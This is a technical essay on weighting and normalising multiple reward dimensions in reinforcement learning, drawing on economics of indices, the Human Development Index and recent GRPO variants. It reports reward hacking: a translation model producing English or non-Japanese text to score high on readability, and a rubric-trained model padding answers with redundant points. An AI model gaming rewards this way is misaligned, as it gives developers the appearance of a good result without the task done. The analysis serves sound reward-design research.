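Both methods get a common unit by asking somebody for it. Economists have worked out what is possible without one. *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, by Welsch, gives an example with Dutch pollution data from 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. But a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so the phosphorus can equally be written as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two numbers, falls in both cases.

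Welsch calls an index meaningful if no permissible change of units or zero points can reverse its rankings. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, determined which indices meet this condition, assuming that an index has no sudden jumps and never falls when a score improves.

| What one may change without losing information | Meaningful rules |
|---|---|
| The zero and the unit of each dimension separately | Ranking by a single dimension and ignoring the others |
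| Each zero separately, but the unit only for all dimensions together | Weighted sum |
| Each unit separately, with fixed zeros and positive scores | Weighted geometric mean |
| Only the unit, for all dimensions together | A wider family that includes both means |

The first row is a problem for anyone who wants to add scores from unrelated interval scales. The same problem arises when combining the preferences of a group of people. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. These include that no single person always gets their way, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people compare those two. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that replacing the rankings with interval-scale utilities doesn't remove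 this impossibility if each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit.

If only two options count and the zero and unit of a scale can be chosen freely, any two different scores can be rewritten as 0 and 1. This leaves only their order, so Arrow's result applies again.

Ranking options by which does better on more dimensions can also produce a circle. In another of Welsch's examples, the levels of three pollutants are 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. The second year is worse than the first on two pollutants, the third is worse than the second on two, and the first is worse than the third on two. A developer who takes observed end points from each pair of responses can get the same circular ranking, because in a pair the better score on each dimension always becomes 1 and the worse one 0.

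These results don't apply to the normalised average, because its stated end points supply the missing unit. When the developer fixes the end points and the weights, they declare that a certain number of helpfulness points equals a certain number of errors, which puts the scores in the table's second row. Welsch says such outside reference values are always somewhat arbitrary. They are least arbitrary when the dimensions have a common effect, as phosphorus and nitrogen do. A company that knew how many minutes of staff time each factual error and each unsolved problem takes up could add up the minutes.

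### The same range for everyone

Normalising scores to between 0 and 1 and adding them is an old proposal for combining the preferences of a group of people. Economists can derive a person's utilities from choices between lotteries, but only on an interval scale. The utilities alone can't show whether Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka. Relative utilitarianism gives each person's worst option a 0 and best option a 1, then adds up the scores, just as the combined reward does with evaluation dimensions.

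Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives the rule from three conditions:

- If a society consists of two groups and both prefer one lottery to another, so does the society.
- It makes no difference which person holds which preferences.
- Options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the remaining options don't affect the ranking of those remaining options.

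Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions when there are at least three people, at least four options and sufficiently varied preferences. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by weakening Arrow's conditions, mainly so that strength of preference can count. They accept that this strength has to be measured by comparison with other options. The gap between two options is measured against the gap between a person's best and worst, so the other options inevitably affect the result. The same dependence let a third response reverse the order of two others under observed ranges.

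Sen doubted that the rule could be called fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. For example, one could give each person's worst option a 0 and make that person's scores add up to 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise a more concrete objection to equal ranges. They mostly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weight each theory by its probability. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family only by lying to a murderer at her door. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie has to tell the truth. The theory that forbids lying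 puts nearly every act at one end of its scale or the other, while most acts are close together on the utilitarian scale.

They propose equalising the variance instead, which is the square of the standard deviation and depends on all the options, not just the two extremes. One of their arguments is geometrical. It treats a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point and measures the distance to the nearest theory that scores all options equally. Putting every theory at the same straight-line distance requires equal variances, whereas the ranges have to be equal if distance means the largest gap on any one option. The geometry therefore doesn't determine whether to equalise variance or range, but a second argument, based on the power of a vote to change an outcome for the better, also favours variance.

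Much of this debate does not apply to the dimensions of a single response. Dhillon names the condition about swapping people as the most likely source of comparability in the derivation, because it rules out a different scale for each person. The condition is wrong for dimensions, since swapping a reply's scores for factual accuracy and tone ought to change its reward. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Likewise, giving politeness a low weight is unfair to no one. They speculate that their methods could help a government weigh welfare against the environment when it wants to give both equal consideration, but a developer who has a view about how much tone matters has no reason to want equal consideration for each dimension.

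Their criticism of ranges does apply here, because a pass-or-fail check uses both ends of its scale while a quality score may rarely approach either. Their argument against normalising separately within each decision also applies. Doing so makes every decision equally important to every theory, and taking the minimum and maximum from each group of responses likewise lets a minor leak count as much as a catastrophic one.

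### The price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index has used a version of this method since 1990 to combine countries' life expectancy, education and income. *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) sets fixed end points of 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and of $100 and $75,000 for yearly income per person. It calls the lower end points "natural zeros" and the upper ones "aspirational targets". The index uses the logarithm of income, so doubling income adds the same amount to the income score at any level. Until 2010 the index was the plain average of the three normalised scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

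Both versions put a price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes and today's end points, the price under the plain average is about 10% of a country's income per person, wherever the country stands. With the geometric mean, for an income *y* and a life expectancy *L*, it is

$$\frac{y \, \ln(y/100)}{L - 20}$$

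Three invented countries show the difference:

| Income per person | Life expectancy | Price of a year, plain average | Price of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 50 | $11 | $0.35 |
| $1,000 | 60 | $102 | $58 |
| $60,000 | 82 | $6,111 | $6,191 |

The price is very low in the poorest country because its income is close to the lower end point. Its normalised income is only about 0.014, so an extra 35 cents raises that value by about 3.3%. This is enough to make up for losing one of the 30 years by which its life expectancy exceeds the minimum.

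Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, finds the same pattern in the real data. He calculates that the 2010 index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, while average income differed by a factor of 460. A policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year and raised income by 52 cents per person would have raised the country's score. The geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the index values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

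Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI Tells Us about Africa*. He argues that under a plain average, an HIV epidemic gives a country no more reason to improve health than it had before, whereas under the geometric mean it does. If life expectancy in the second invented country fell from 60 to 40, the price of a year would double to $115. Rodríguez also objects to reading the rates as the value of a life-year, because the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to lead a life they value. Extra income adds very little to these in a rich country, so it takes thousands of dollars to match a year of life there.

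That explains why the price is high in rich countries, but not why it fell so far in poor ones. The plain average also used the logarithm of income, and it still gives $11 in the first row of the table. Ravallion (2010) makes a similar point in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, noting that the weight on longevity itself had dropped in poor countries. He also finds it odd to call the trade-offs irrelevant while defending a change whose whole purpose was to alter them. He is right about this, and the point applies more strongly to rewards. A government is unlikely to give up a year of its citizens' lives for 52 cents just to improve its index, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever trade raises the reward.

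The critics disagreed about the right price. Fleurbaey and Ponthière report in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* that Anand objected that an extra year of life should count equally in rich and poor countries. Under the plain average it did in one sense, because an extra year added the same amount to the index everywhere, but its price in dollars still rose with income. Ravallion preferred a different formula, which makes dimensions imperfect substitutes without the geometric mean's extreme trade-off rates. Zambrano compared this formula with the HDI in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* and found that Ravallion's has more sensible trade-offs but the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. A developer who checks only a reward's trade-off rates, or only how it ranks a sample of responses, could therefore miss a fault that the other check would reveal.

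## Equal weights and unequal influence

A developer who can't say how many errors a point of helpfulness is worth will probably give every dimension the same weight. Psychologists found in the 1970s that equal weights predict surprisingly well, but they were using them to rank people, which is a different task from training a model. Equal weights also rarely give dimensions equal influence on the total.

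### The case for equal weights

The psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared ways of predicting outcomes such as success in graduate school. The standard method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. The alternative turns each predictor into a z-score and adds the z-scores with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the real outcomes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The regression column shows results for cases that weren't used to fit the weights.

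| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two panels) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat regression on both groups of students. With few cases, regression partly fits chance patterns that don't recur. Dawes puts the minimum for regression at 15 or 20 cases per predictor. Regression clearly beat equal weights on the patient data, which had 78 cases for each of its 11 predictors.

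Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives a mathematical reason why equal weights lose so little. If the predictors are z-scores and uncorrelated, using a weight *a* instead of the best weight *β* loses a share (*β* − *a*)² of the outcome's variance. Suppose the best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone uses 0.5 for all of them. The average loss is then 0.5²/12, or 1/48, per predictor, which is about 6% of the variance for three predictors. (Wainer prints 1/96, because the calculation leaves out a division by the width of the interval.)

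Both authors say that equal weighting requires every predictor to point in the right direction. The predictors should also be positively correlated, or at least not negatively correlated, and they have to be standardised, which here means having equal standard deviations. Dawes calls equal weighting without standardisation "nonsensical". Min-max normalisation doesn't meet this requirement, because it equalises the ranges but leaves the standard deviations unequal.

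The condition about correlation is easy to check with two standardised dimensions, X and Y. One developer gives Y double weight and uses X + 2Y, while another uses 2X + Y. If X and Y have a correlation of *ρ*, the two totals have a correlation of (4 + 5*ρ*)/(5 + 4*ρ*):

| Correlation of X and Y | Correlation of the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

The choice of weights has little effect when the dimensions rise and fall together, but it may matter more than anything else in the formula when they conflict, as keeping a secret and building trust can.

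### Choosing responses and training on them

A graduate school ranks the applicants it has, whereas training produces new responses and moves towards those the formula scores highest, so the effect of a small error in the weights can grow.

Suppose a developer values accuracy at 0.6 and detail at 0.4 but uses equal weights. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, the reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the true value to the developer, so the two rank most existing responses the same way. But suppose the model finds a way of writing that gains 0.12 on detail for each 0.10 it loses on accuracy. The reward rises by 0.01 (0.06 − 0.05), while the true value falls by 0.012 (0.048 − 0.06). Training will keep reinforcing this trade for as long as it is available.

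Yu and colleagues directly compared the two tasks. They trained several models to predict rewards for single utterances. They used each model to pick one of several candidate utterances written by the behaviour-cloned agent and, separately, to provide the reward for training the agent with GRPO. Without either, the agent's goal score on SOTOPIA-hard was 6.76.

| Reward | Goal score when choosing | Goal score after training |
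|---|---|---|
| Conversation's goal score, same for every utterance | 6.79 | 5.61 |
| Goal score, adjusted for each utterance's contribution | 6.97 | 7.21 |
| Equal average of goal, knowledge and relationship | 6.85 | 7.81 |

How well a reward ranks existing responses is a poor guide to what training on it will do. The first reward did no harm when used to choose among responses, but training on it was harmful. The equal average was mediocre for choosing, yet it was the best of the three for training.

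### Calculating the effective weight

A dimension can affect a ranking only if its scores differ between responses. A dimension's effective weight measures how much of the variation in the total comes from that dimension. It is calculated from covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive if the two tend to rise together, and a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance.

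If the reward *r* is the sum of the normalised scores *x* times their nominal weights *w*, its variance splits into one term per dimension:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Cov}\Big(\sum_m w_m x_m,\; r\Big) = \sum_m w_m \,\text{Cov}(x_m, r)$$

Dividing by the variance of the reward gives the effective weight:

$$e_m = \frac{w_m \,\text{Cov}(x_m, r)}{\text{Var}(r)}$$

The effective weights add up to 1. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, each dimension's effective weight is proportional to the square of the product of its nominal weight and its standard deviation.

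For example, a reward could combine politeness and correctness, two uncorrelated dimensions that both run from 0 to 1, with nominal weights of one half. Politeness has a standard deviation of 0.05 because nearly all responses are polite, and correctness has a standard deviation of 0.25. Politeness then contributes (0.5 × 0.05)² = 0.000625 to the variance of the reward, and correctness contributes (0.5 × 0.25)² = 0.015625. These are about 4% and 96% of the total.

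The same thing happens in real data with the seven SOTOPIA dimensions. The effective weights below are calculated from Yu and colleagues' average scores on SOTOPIA-hard for their ten training methods.

| Dimension | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14.3% | 38.6% |
| Goal completion | 14.3% | 26.3% |
| Relationship | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Financial benefit | 14.3% | 9.4% |
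| Believability | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| Social rules | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| Secret-keeping | 14.3% | −2.4% |

Three dimensions account for 91% of the differences between the ten models. Secret-keeping averages between −0.04 and 0 for nine of the models, so it can barely affect their order. Its effective weight is negative because the tenth model, which leaked the most, also had the highest total. These figures compare averages over many conversations. A developer who trains with GRPO should calculate the effective weights within each group of responses, and they will differ from one group to the next.

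Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) drew this distinction between nominal weight and actual importance for published rankings.

An unequal effective weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If every response is polite, politeness shouldn't decide which one gets the highest reward. In the example with politeness and correctness, equal effective weights would require nominal weights of 0.83 and 0.17, and a tenth of a point of politeness would then offset half a point of correctness. A developer who has worked out the right trade-off rates should keep them and accept the resulting effective weights. The mistake is to give secret-keeping a weight of one seventh and assume that it will therefore have a seventh of the influence on training.

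### Counting the same thing twice

An aspect's influence also depends on how many criteria the developer splits it into. Suppose a judge scores answers on five equally weighted criteria: correctness, citing a source, conciseness, friendly tone and good formatting. The last three concern style, so style gets 60% of the weight, although nobody chose that figure.

Dawes describes a case where this happened. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and policymakers agreed that the choice should depend on how well a bullet stops an attacker, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. They couldn't agree on the weights, so two researchers suggested equal ones, and the city adopted a bullet chosen on that basis. But the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how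 deeply the bullet penetrates. Two thirds of the weight therefore went to one physical property. This can be defended, since the person shot and the bystander are different people, but it should be a deliberate choice.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, studied the effect in training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on prompts each paired with a rubric, a list of weighted pass-or-fail criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a response met. They had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. A dimension's share of the reward is the total weight of its criteria, so dimensions with many criteria dominate.

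During training, the total kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on the criteria for conciseness fell steadily, because the model had learned to meet more criteria by listing redundant or irrelevant points. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8 and then averaged 67.4 over the last third of training.

Averaging the five dimensions equally, instead of all the criteria, made things worse, with a late average of 64.8. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the unequal spread of the dimension scores, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose one dimension has a single criterion and another has ten, and a response passes each criterion with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. If all eleven criteria count equally, the larger dimension supplies 10/11 of the variance. Weighting the two dimensions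 equally reverses this imbalance without reducing it, because the ten criteria partly average out and the single criterion then supplies 10/11 of the variance.

The method that worked, adapted from *GDPO*, converts each dimension into z-scores within the group of responses before averaging. The late average on Arena-Hard rose to 72.5, and responses at the end of training were 13% shorter than with the original reward. The total rubric score rose about as fast as before, so the improvement didn't come from slower training.

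The method did better than randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria on chat and science prompts, where the weights of the dimensions were very uneven. The two methods were about level on medical prompts, where the weights were more balanced. One would expect this if double counting was the problem.

Overlap also matters when a developer adds a general quality score to a rubric. In the same study, a model that predicts which response people prefer gave a late average of 77.1 when it was the only reward. Adding its score to the rubric as one more dimension raised this to 78.1. But a general score already reflects much of what the rubric measures, so those aspects counted twice. To remove the overlap, the researchers put the general score last, used regression to predict each dimension's score from those before it, and kept only the part left unexplained. This raised the late average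 to 79.6.

### Criteria that the judge scores unevenly

Even criteria that don't overlap can have unequal influence, because a judge may be more decisive about some than about others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether a response met each criterion, and scored the response as the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A criterion's "reward gain" is the average score of responses that really meet it minus the average score of those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. If one criterion has a gain of 30 and another a gain of 10, meeting the first raises the total three times as much, although their weights are equal.

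The researchers then removed the imbalance by using the true labels to rescale the scores on every criterion, so that responses that failed it averaged 0 and responses that met it averaged 1. This made the rankings worse, and the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

Rescaling also magnifies noise. Suppose the judge's scores are typically off by 5 points. Dividing by a gain of 30 turns this error into 0.17, while dividing by a gain of 10 turns it into 0.5. A small gain often means that the judge can't detect whether a response meets the criterion, and equalising the gains gives such a criterion more influence on the reward.

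Fan and colleagues had more success with limiting extreme scores. Their method splits all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. This prevents one huge score on a single criterion from outweighing several other criteria. The share of perfectly ordered groups rose from 75.3% to 77.2% on the first data set. They also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench, which scores writing from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Training on the raw scores raised this to 45.8, and training on the limited scores raised it to 52.2, each averaged over three runs.

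The study separately tested the importance weights that came with the data set in place of equal weights. They improved the ranking in four of the ten combinations of judge and scoring method, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. Weights learned from labelled examples improved it in nine. But the study's correct ranking orders responses by the number of criteria they meet, which treats all criteria as equally important. Importance weights were unlikely to help recover that ranking, so the result doesn't show that they are useless.

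Another option is to base weights on how reliable each criterion is. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and compared the ratings with people's choices between pairs of responses. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale and zero when they are all the same. Ratings on high-entropy rules matched people's choices less often, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 over the combined data. High-entropy ratings also tend to have a large variance, so equal weights can give the least accurate rules the most influence.

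Their method makes each weight proportional to *e* to the power of minus half the entropy. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over eleven values would get 30% of the weight, and one that splits evenly between two values would get 70%. The researchers tested the combined scores on the safety part of RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses:

| Weights | Accuracy, first base model | Accuracy, second base model |
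|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random (average of three draws) | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Based on entropy | 88.5% | 83.1% |

On the second model, even random weights beat equal ones. Most of the improvement on the first model came from one of the five subsets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The test also covers only the ranking of existing pairs. Low entropy doesn't always indicate a good rule, because a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the highest weight.

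### When the weights hardly matter

Other studies suggest that developers needn't worry much about weights. The strongest support for a plain average in training comes from Yu and colleagues. Their agent trained on an equal average of goal completion, knowledge and relationship scored 7.81 for goal completion, compared with 7.21 for an agent trained on goal completion alone. GPT-4o gave these scores and had also labelled the training data. When four other language models did the scoring, the gains were 0.56 to 0.90. Human raters saw almost no improvement, scoring the two agents 5.80 and 5.89.

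Yu and colleagues write that the choice of weights has little impact on performance. Their own figures for SOTOPIA-hard don't fit this well:

| Weights (goal : knowledge : relationship) | Goal | Knowledge | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 7.81 | 5.53 | 3.41 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 7.05 | 4.98 | 2.43 |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 7.41 | 5.19 | 3.06 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 7.27 | 5.95 | 3.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1, plus believability with the same weight | 6.30 | 4.50 | 2.16 |

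Doubling the weight on goal completion lowered the goal score by 0.76, more than the whole gain from adding the other two dimensions. The researchers conclude in their appendix that changing the weights consistently hurts performance, so equal weights are a robust choice.

In all three cases, however, the dimension with the doubled weight ended up lower than under equal weights. Adding believability pushed the goal score below the untrained agent's 6.76, although training on believability alone had raised it to 6.93. It also lowered believability from 9.01 to 8.78. It's hard to see how the weights alone could cause this. Training runs with the same settings can end differently, and the table has only one result per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The figures support neither the claim that weights don't matter nor the claim that equal weights are best.

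Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, ran a cleaner test. They kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, varied how the verdicts were combined, and measured how often the higher total went to the response that people preferred. An alternative weighting scheme changed the accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and from 73.0% to 73.3% with another. Grouping the criteria into a hierarchy didn't help either. The original weights came from a language model, which had rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The study therefore shows that refining reasonable weights gains little, but not how equal weights would have performed.

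We should expect such results when there are many criteria with similar standard deviations and no strong conflicts. With ten uncorrelated criteria, two at each importance from 1 to 5, the weighted total and the plain average have a correlation of 0.90. If every pair of criteria instead has a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 0.98, and the two scores will rank responses differently only when they are nearly tied.

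The three dimensions in Yu and colleagues' reward also support each other to some extent. Training on relationship alone raised the goal score to 7.24, slightly more than training on the goal itself did. But SOTOPIA's secret-keeping dimension can conflict with all three, and if a model improves by giving away information, the otherwise harmless choice of weights will become important.

### Redrawing the weights

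A developer can check how much a ranking depends on the weights without training anything. The developer takes a few hundred pairs of existing responses, records which response in each pair wins under equal weights, then redraws the weights thousands of times and counts how often the order flips. To make every set of weights that adds up to 1 equally likely, the developer can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, take minus its logarithm, and divide each result by the sum of the results. Dawes and a colleague used a similar procedure, with 10,000 sets of random weights for each prediction task. For students' grades, predictions made with random weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the outcome, compared with 0.60 for equal weights.

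Applied to the average scores of three pairs of Yu and colleagues' models on SOTOPIA-hard, the test gives very different answers:

| Pair, named by training reward (winner under equal weights first) | Raw averages | Order flips in |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, goal only | 3.80 and 3.49 | 1% of draws |
| Relationship only, goal only | 3.60 and 3.49 | 27% of draws |
| Knowledge only, relationship only | 3.61 and 3.60 | 48% of draws |

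The first result holds under almost any weights. It reverses only when secret-keeping gets a very large weight, because the combined reward did worse only on that dimension. The second result depends heavily on the weight given to relationships, since the winner leads by 1.12 points there and is level or behind on nearly everything else. The third result could go either way.

Completely random weights include extreme ones that no developer would choose, such as 60% for financial benefit. A stricter version draws each weight from a range the developer's colleagues would defend, for instance between half and double its current value. If many pairs still flip, the developer should read some of them and decide which response should score higher.

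The test is worth repeating during training because it can only detect conflicts that already occur in the responses. On the full set of SOTOPIA tasks, the behaviour-cloned agent averaged −0.09 on secret-keeping, so the weight on that score would have seemed unimportant. The average fell to −0.61 after training on the combined reward, and to −1.31 in the run with double weight on the goal.

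## How the training algorithm changes the weights

Because GRPO compares only the responses to a single prompt, a dimension's effective weight can change with every prompt.

### Only differences within a group count

If all the responses in a group score the same on a dimension, that dimension cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that reflects only the dimensions on which the responses differ, so those dimensions determine the whole update.

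Suppose the reward is the average of the seven normalised SOTOPIA scores, and the model gives two responses to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the responses differ only by one point of knowledge, so their rewards differ by 0.1/7, or 0.014. On the second, they differ only in that one reveals a secret and scores −10 for it, while the other scores 0, so their rewards differ by 1/7, or 0.143. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 on both prompts. The leak changes the reward ten times as much as the point of knowledge, but GRPO keeps that ratio only when both occur in the same group.

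If the one-point gap is a scoring error, GRPO still makes a full-sized update based on it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in a prompt's update, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the rewards' standard deviation therefore quadruples the limit, other things being equal.

Conflicting dimensions can also make the total nearly constant. Suppose one response scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.10 on brevity, and another scores 0.10 on accuracy and 0.91 on brevity. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01, and GRPO again gives −1 and +1, although the two responses are almost equally good by the developer's formula. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists this as one of two weaknesses of adding rewards before normalising. The other is that the reward with the largest scale dominates the divisor.

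A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. In the SOTOPIA example, its advantages are ±0.007 for the point of knowledge and ±0.071 for the leak, so the leak's advantages remain about ten times as large.

### Standard deviation and influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the advantage follows each reward. In a very large group, the correlation between reward *i* and the advantage is

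$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma \, \sigma_i}$$

Here *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of reward *i* (including its nominal weight), *σ* is the standard deviation of the total, and *Xᵢ* is the sum of the covariances between reward *i* and the other rewards. The same formula holds for a small group when these quantities are computed from that group's rewards.

Multiplying this correlation by *σᵢ/σ* gives the effective weight. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation equals *σᵢ/σ*, so it grows with the reward's standard deviation. In the earlier example with politeness and correctness, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and their squares are the effective weights of 4% and 96%.

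When rewards conflict, *Xᵢ* is negative, and a reward's correlation with the advantage can be too. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1, readability has one of 0.3, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Accuracy's correlation with the advantage is then −0.19, and its effective weight is −7%. More accurate responses tend to get lower advantages, so training can reduce accuracy even though the formula rewards it.

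### Readability against accuracy in translation

Ichihara and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, giving equal weight to two rewards. BLEURT is a learned score for translation accuracy, and jReadability rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. Both scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so min-max normalisation with those end points would have changed nothing. But the standard deviation of the readability score was between 2.2 and 3.4 times that of the accuracy score, depending on the model and the type of text.

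To judge the translations independently of the rewards, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare them with those of the model before training. These are the results for Llama, a model from Meta with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Wins over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
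| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with plain GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and some of its outputs contained no Japanese. In one case it rephrased the English sentence in simpler English, which got 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A correct-looking Japanese translation of the same sentence got 0.40 and 0.69, so the English output had the higher total.

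MO-GRPO, the researchers' own method, converts each reward to a z-score within the group and adds the z-scores. Each reward then has a standard deviation of 1, and if the rewards are uncorrelated, they all correlate equally with the advantage. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the other two models, at 76.8% compared with 66.0% for GRPO with one, and 88.8% compared with 53.0% with the other.

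The researchers describe GRPO's behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the developer intended. But GRPO was better than MO-GRPO at maximising the reward formula. For Llama, its two scores add up to 1.50, compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO, and its total is also higher for the other two models. The main fault was in the reward, which rated text in the wrong language as highly readable.

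A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, supports this. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% after training with GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. It also raised the win rate from 33.2% to 71.5% with GRPO and from 71.7% to 74.0% with MO-GRPO. Repairing the reward therefore closed most of the gap between the two methods, but a developer can do that only after noticing the fault, whereas z-scores limited the damage without the repair.

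The z-scores can also use a fixed mean and standard deviation instead of each group's own. In another test, the researchers measured these once for each reward, on older data, and used them throughout training. This also prevented the hacking and worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. They warn that fixed values may not suit every kind of text, since Llama's readability averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts. A developer could avoid the problem of differing averages by fixing only the standard deviations and still subtracting each group's own mean.

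Equal influence can also leave the scores almost unchanged after training. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that favours long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but a developer who wanted better answers would see no improvement in quality.

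### Three steps instead of one

*GDPO*, from Nvidia, reaches nearly the same method by a different argument. Suppose there are two responses to a prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, such as correctness and format. If the first response fails both and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives −1 and +1 in both cases, because the larger gap also has a larger standard deviation. *GDPO* argues that a response which passes both should get a stronger push. (The paper prints ±0.71 instead of ±1, because it uses a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.)

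The method has three steps:

1. Convert each reward separately into z-scores within the group.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch, meaning all the prompts in one training step, and divide by their standard deviation.

In the first case, correctness might give −1 and +1 while format, on which the responses tie, gives 0 and 0. The sums are −1 and +1. In the second case, both rewards give −1 and +1, so the sums are −2 and +2. If these two prompts make up the batch, the standard deviation of the four sums is 1.58. Dividing by it gives final advantages of ±0.63 and ±1.26, so the second prompt still has a stronger effect on the update.

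The third step, which MO-GRPO lacks, prevents the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. The sum of seven uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of 2.65, which would make every update 2.65 times as large as with a single reward. Without this step, some training runs in *GDPO* failed to converge.

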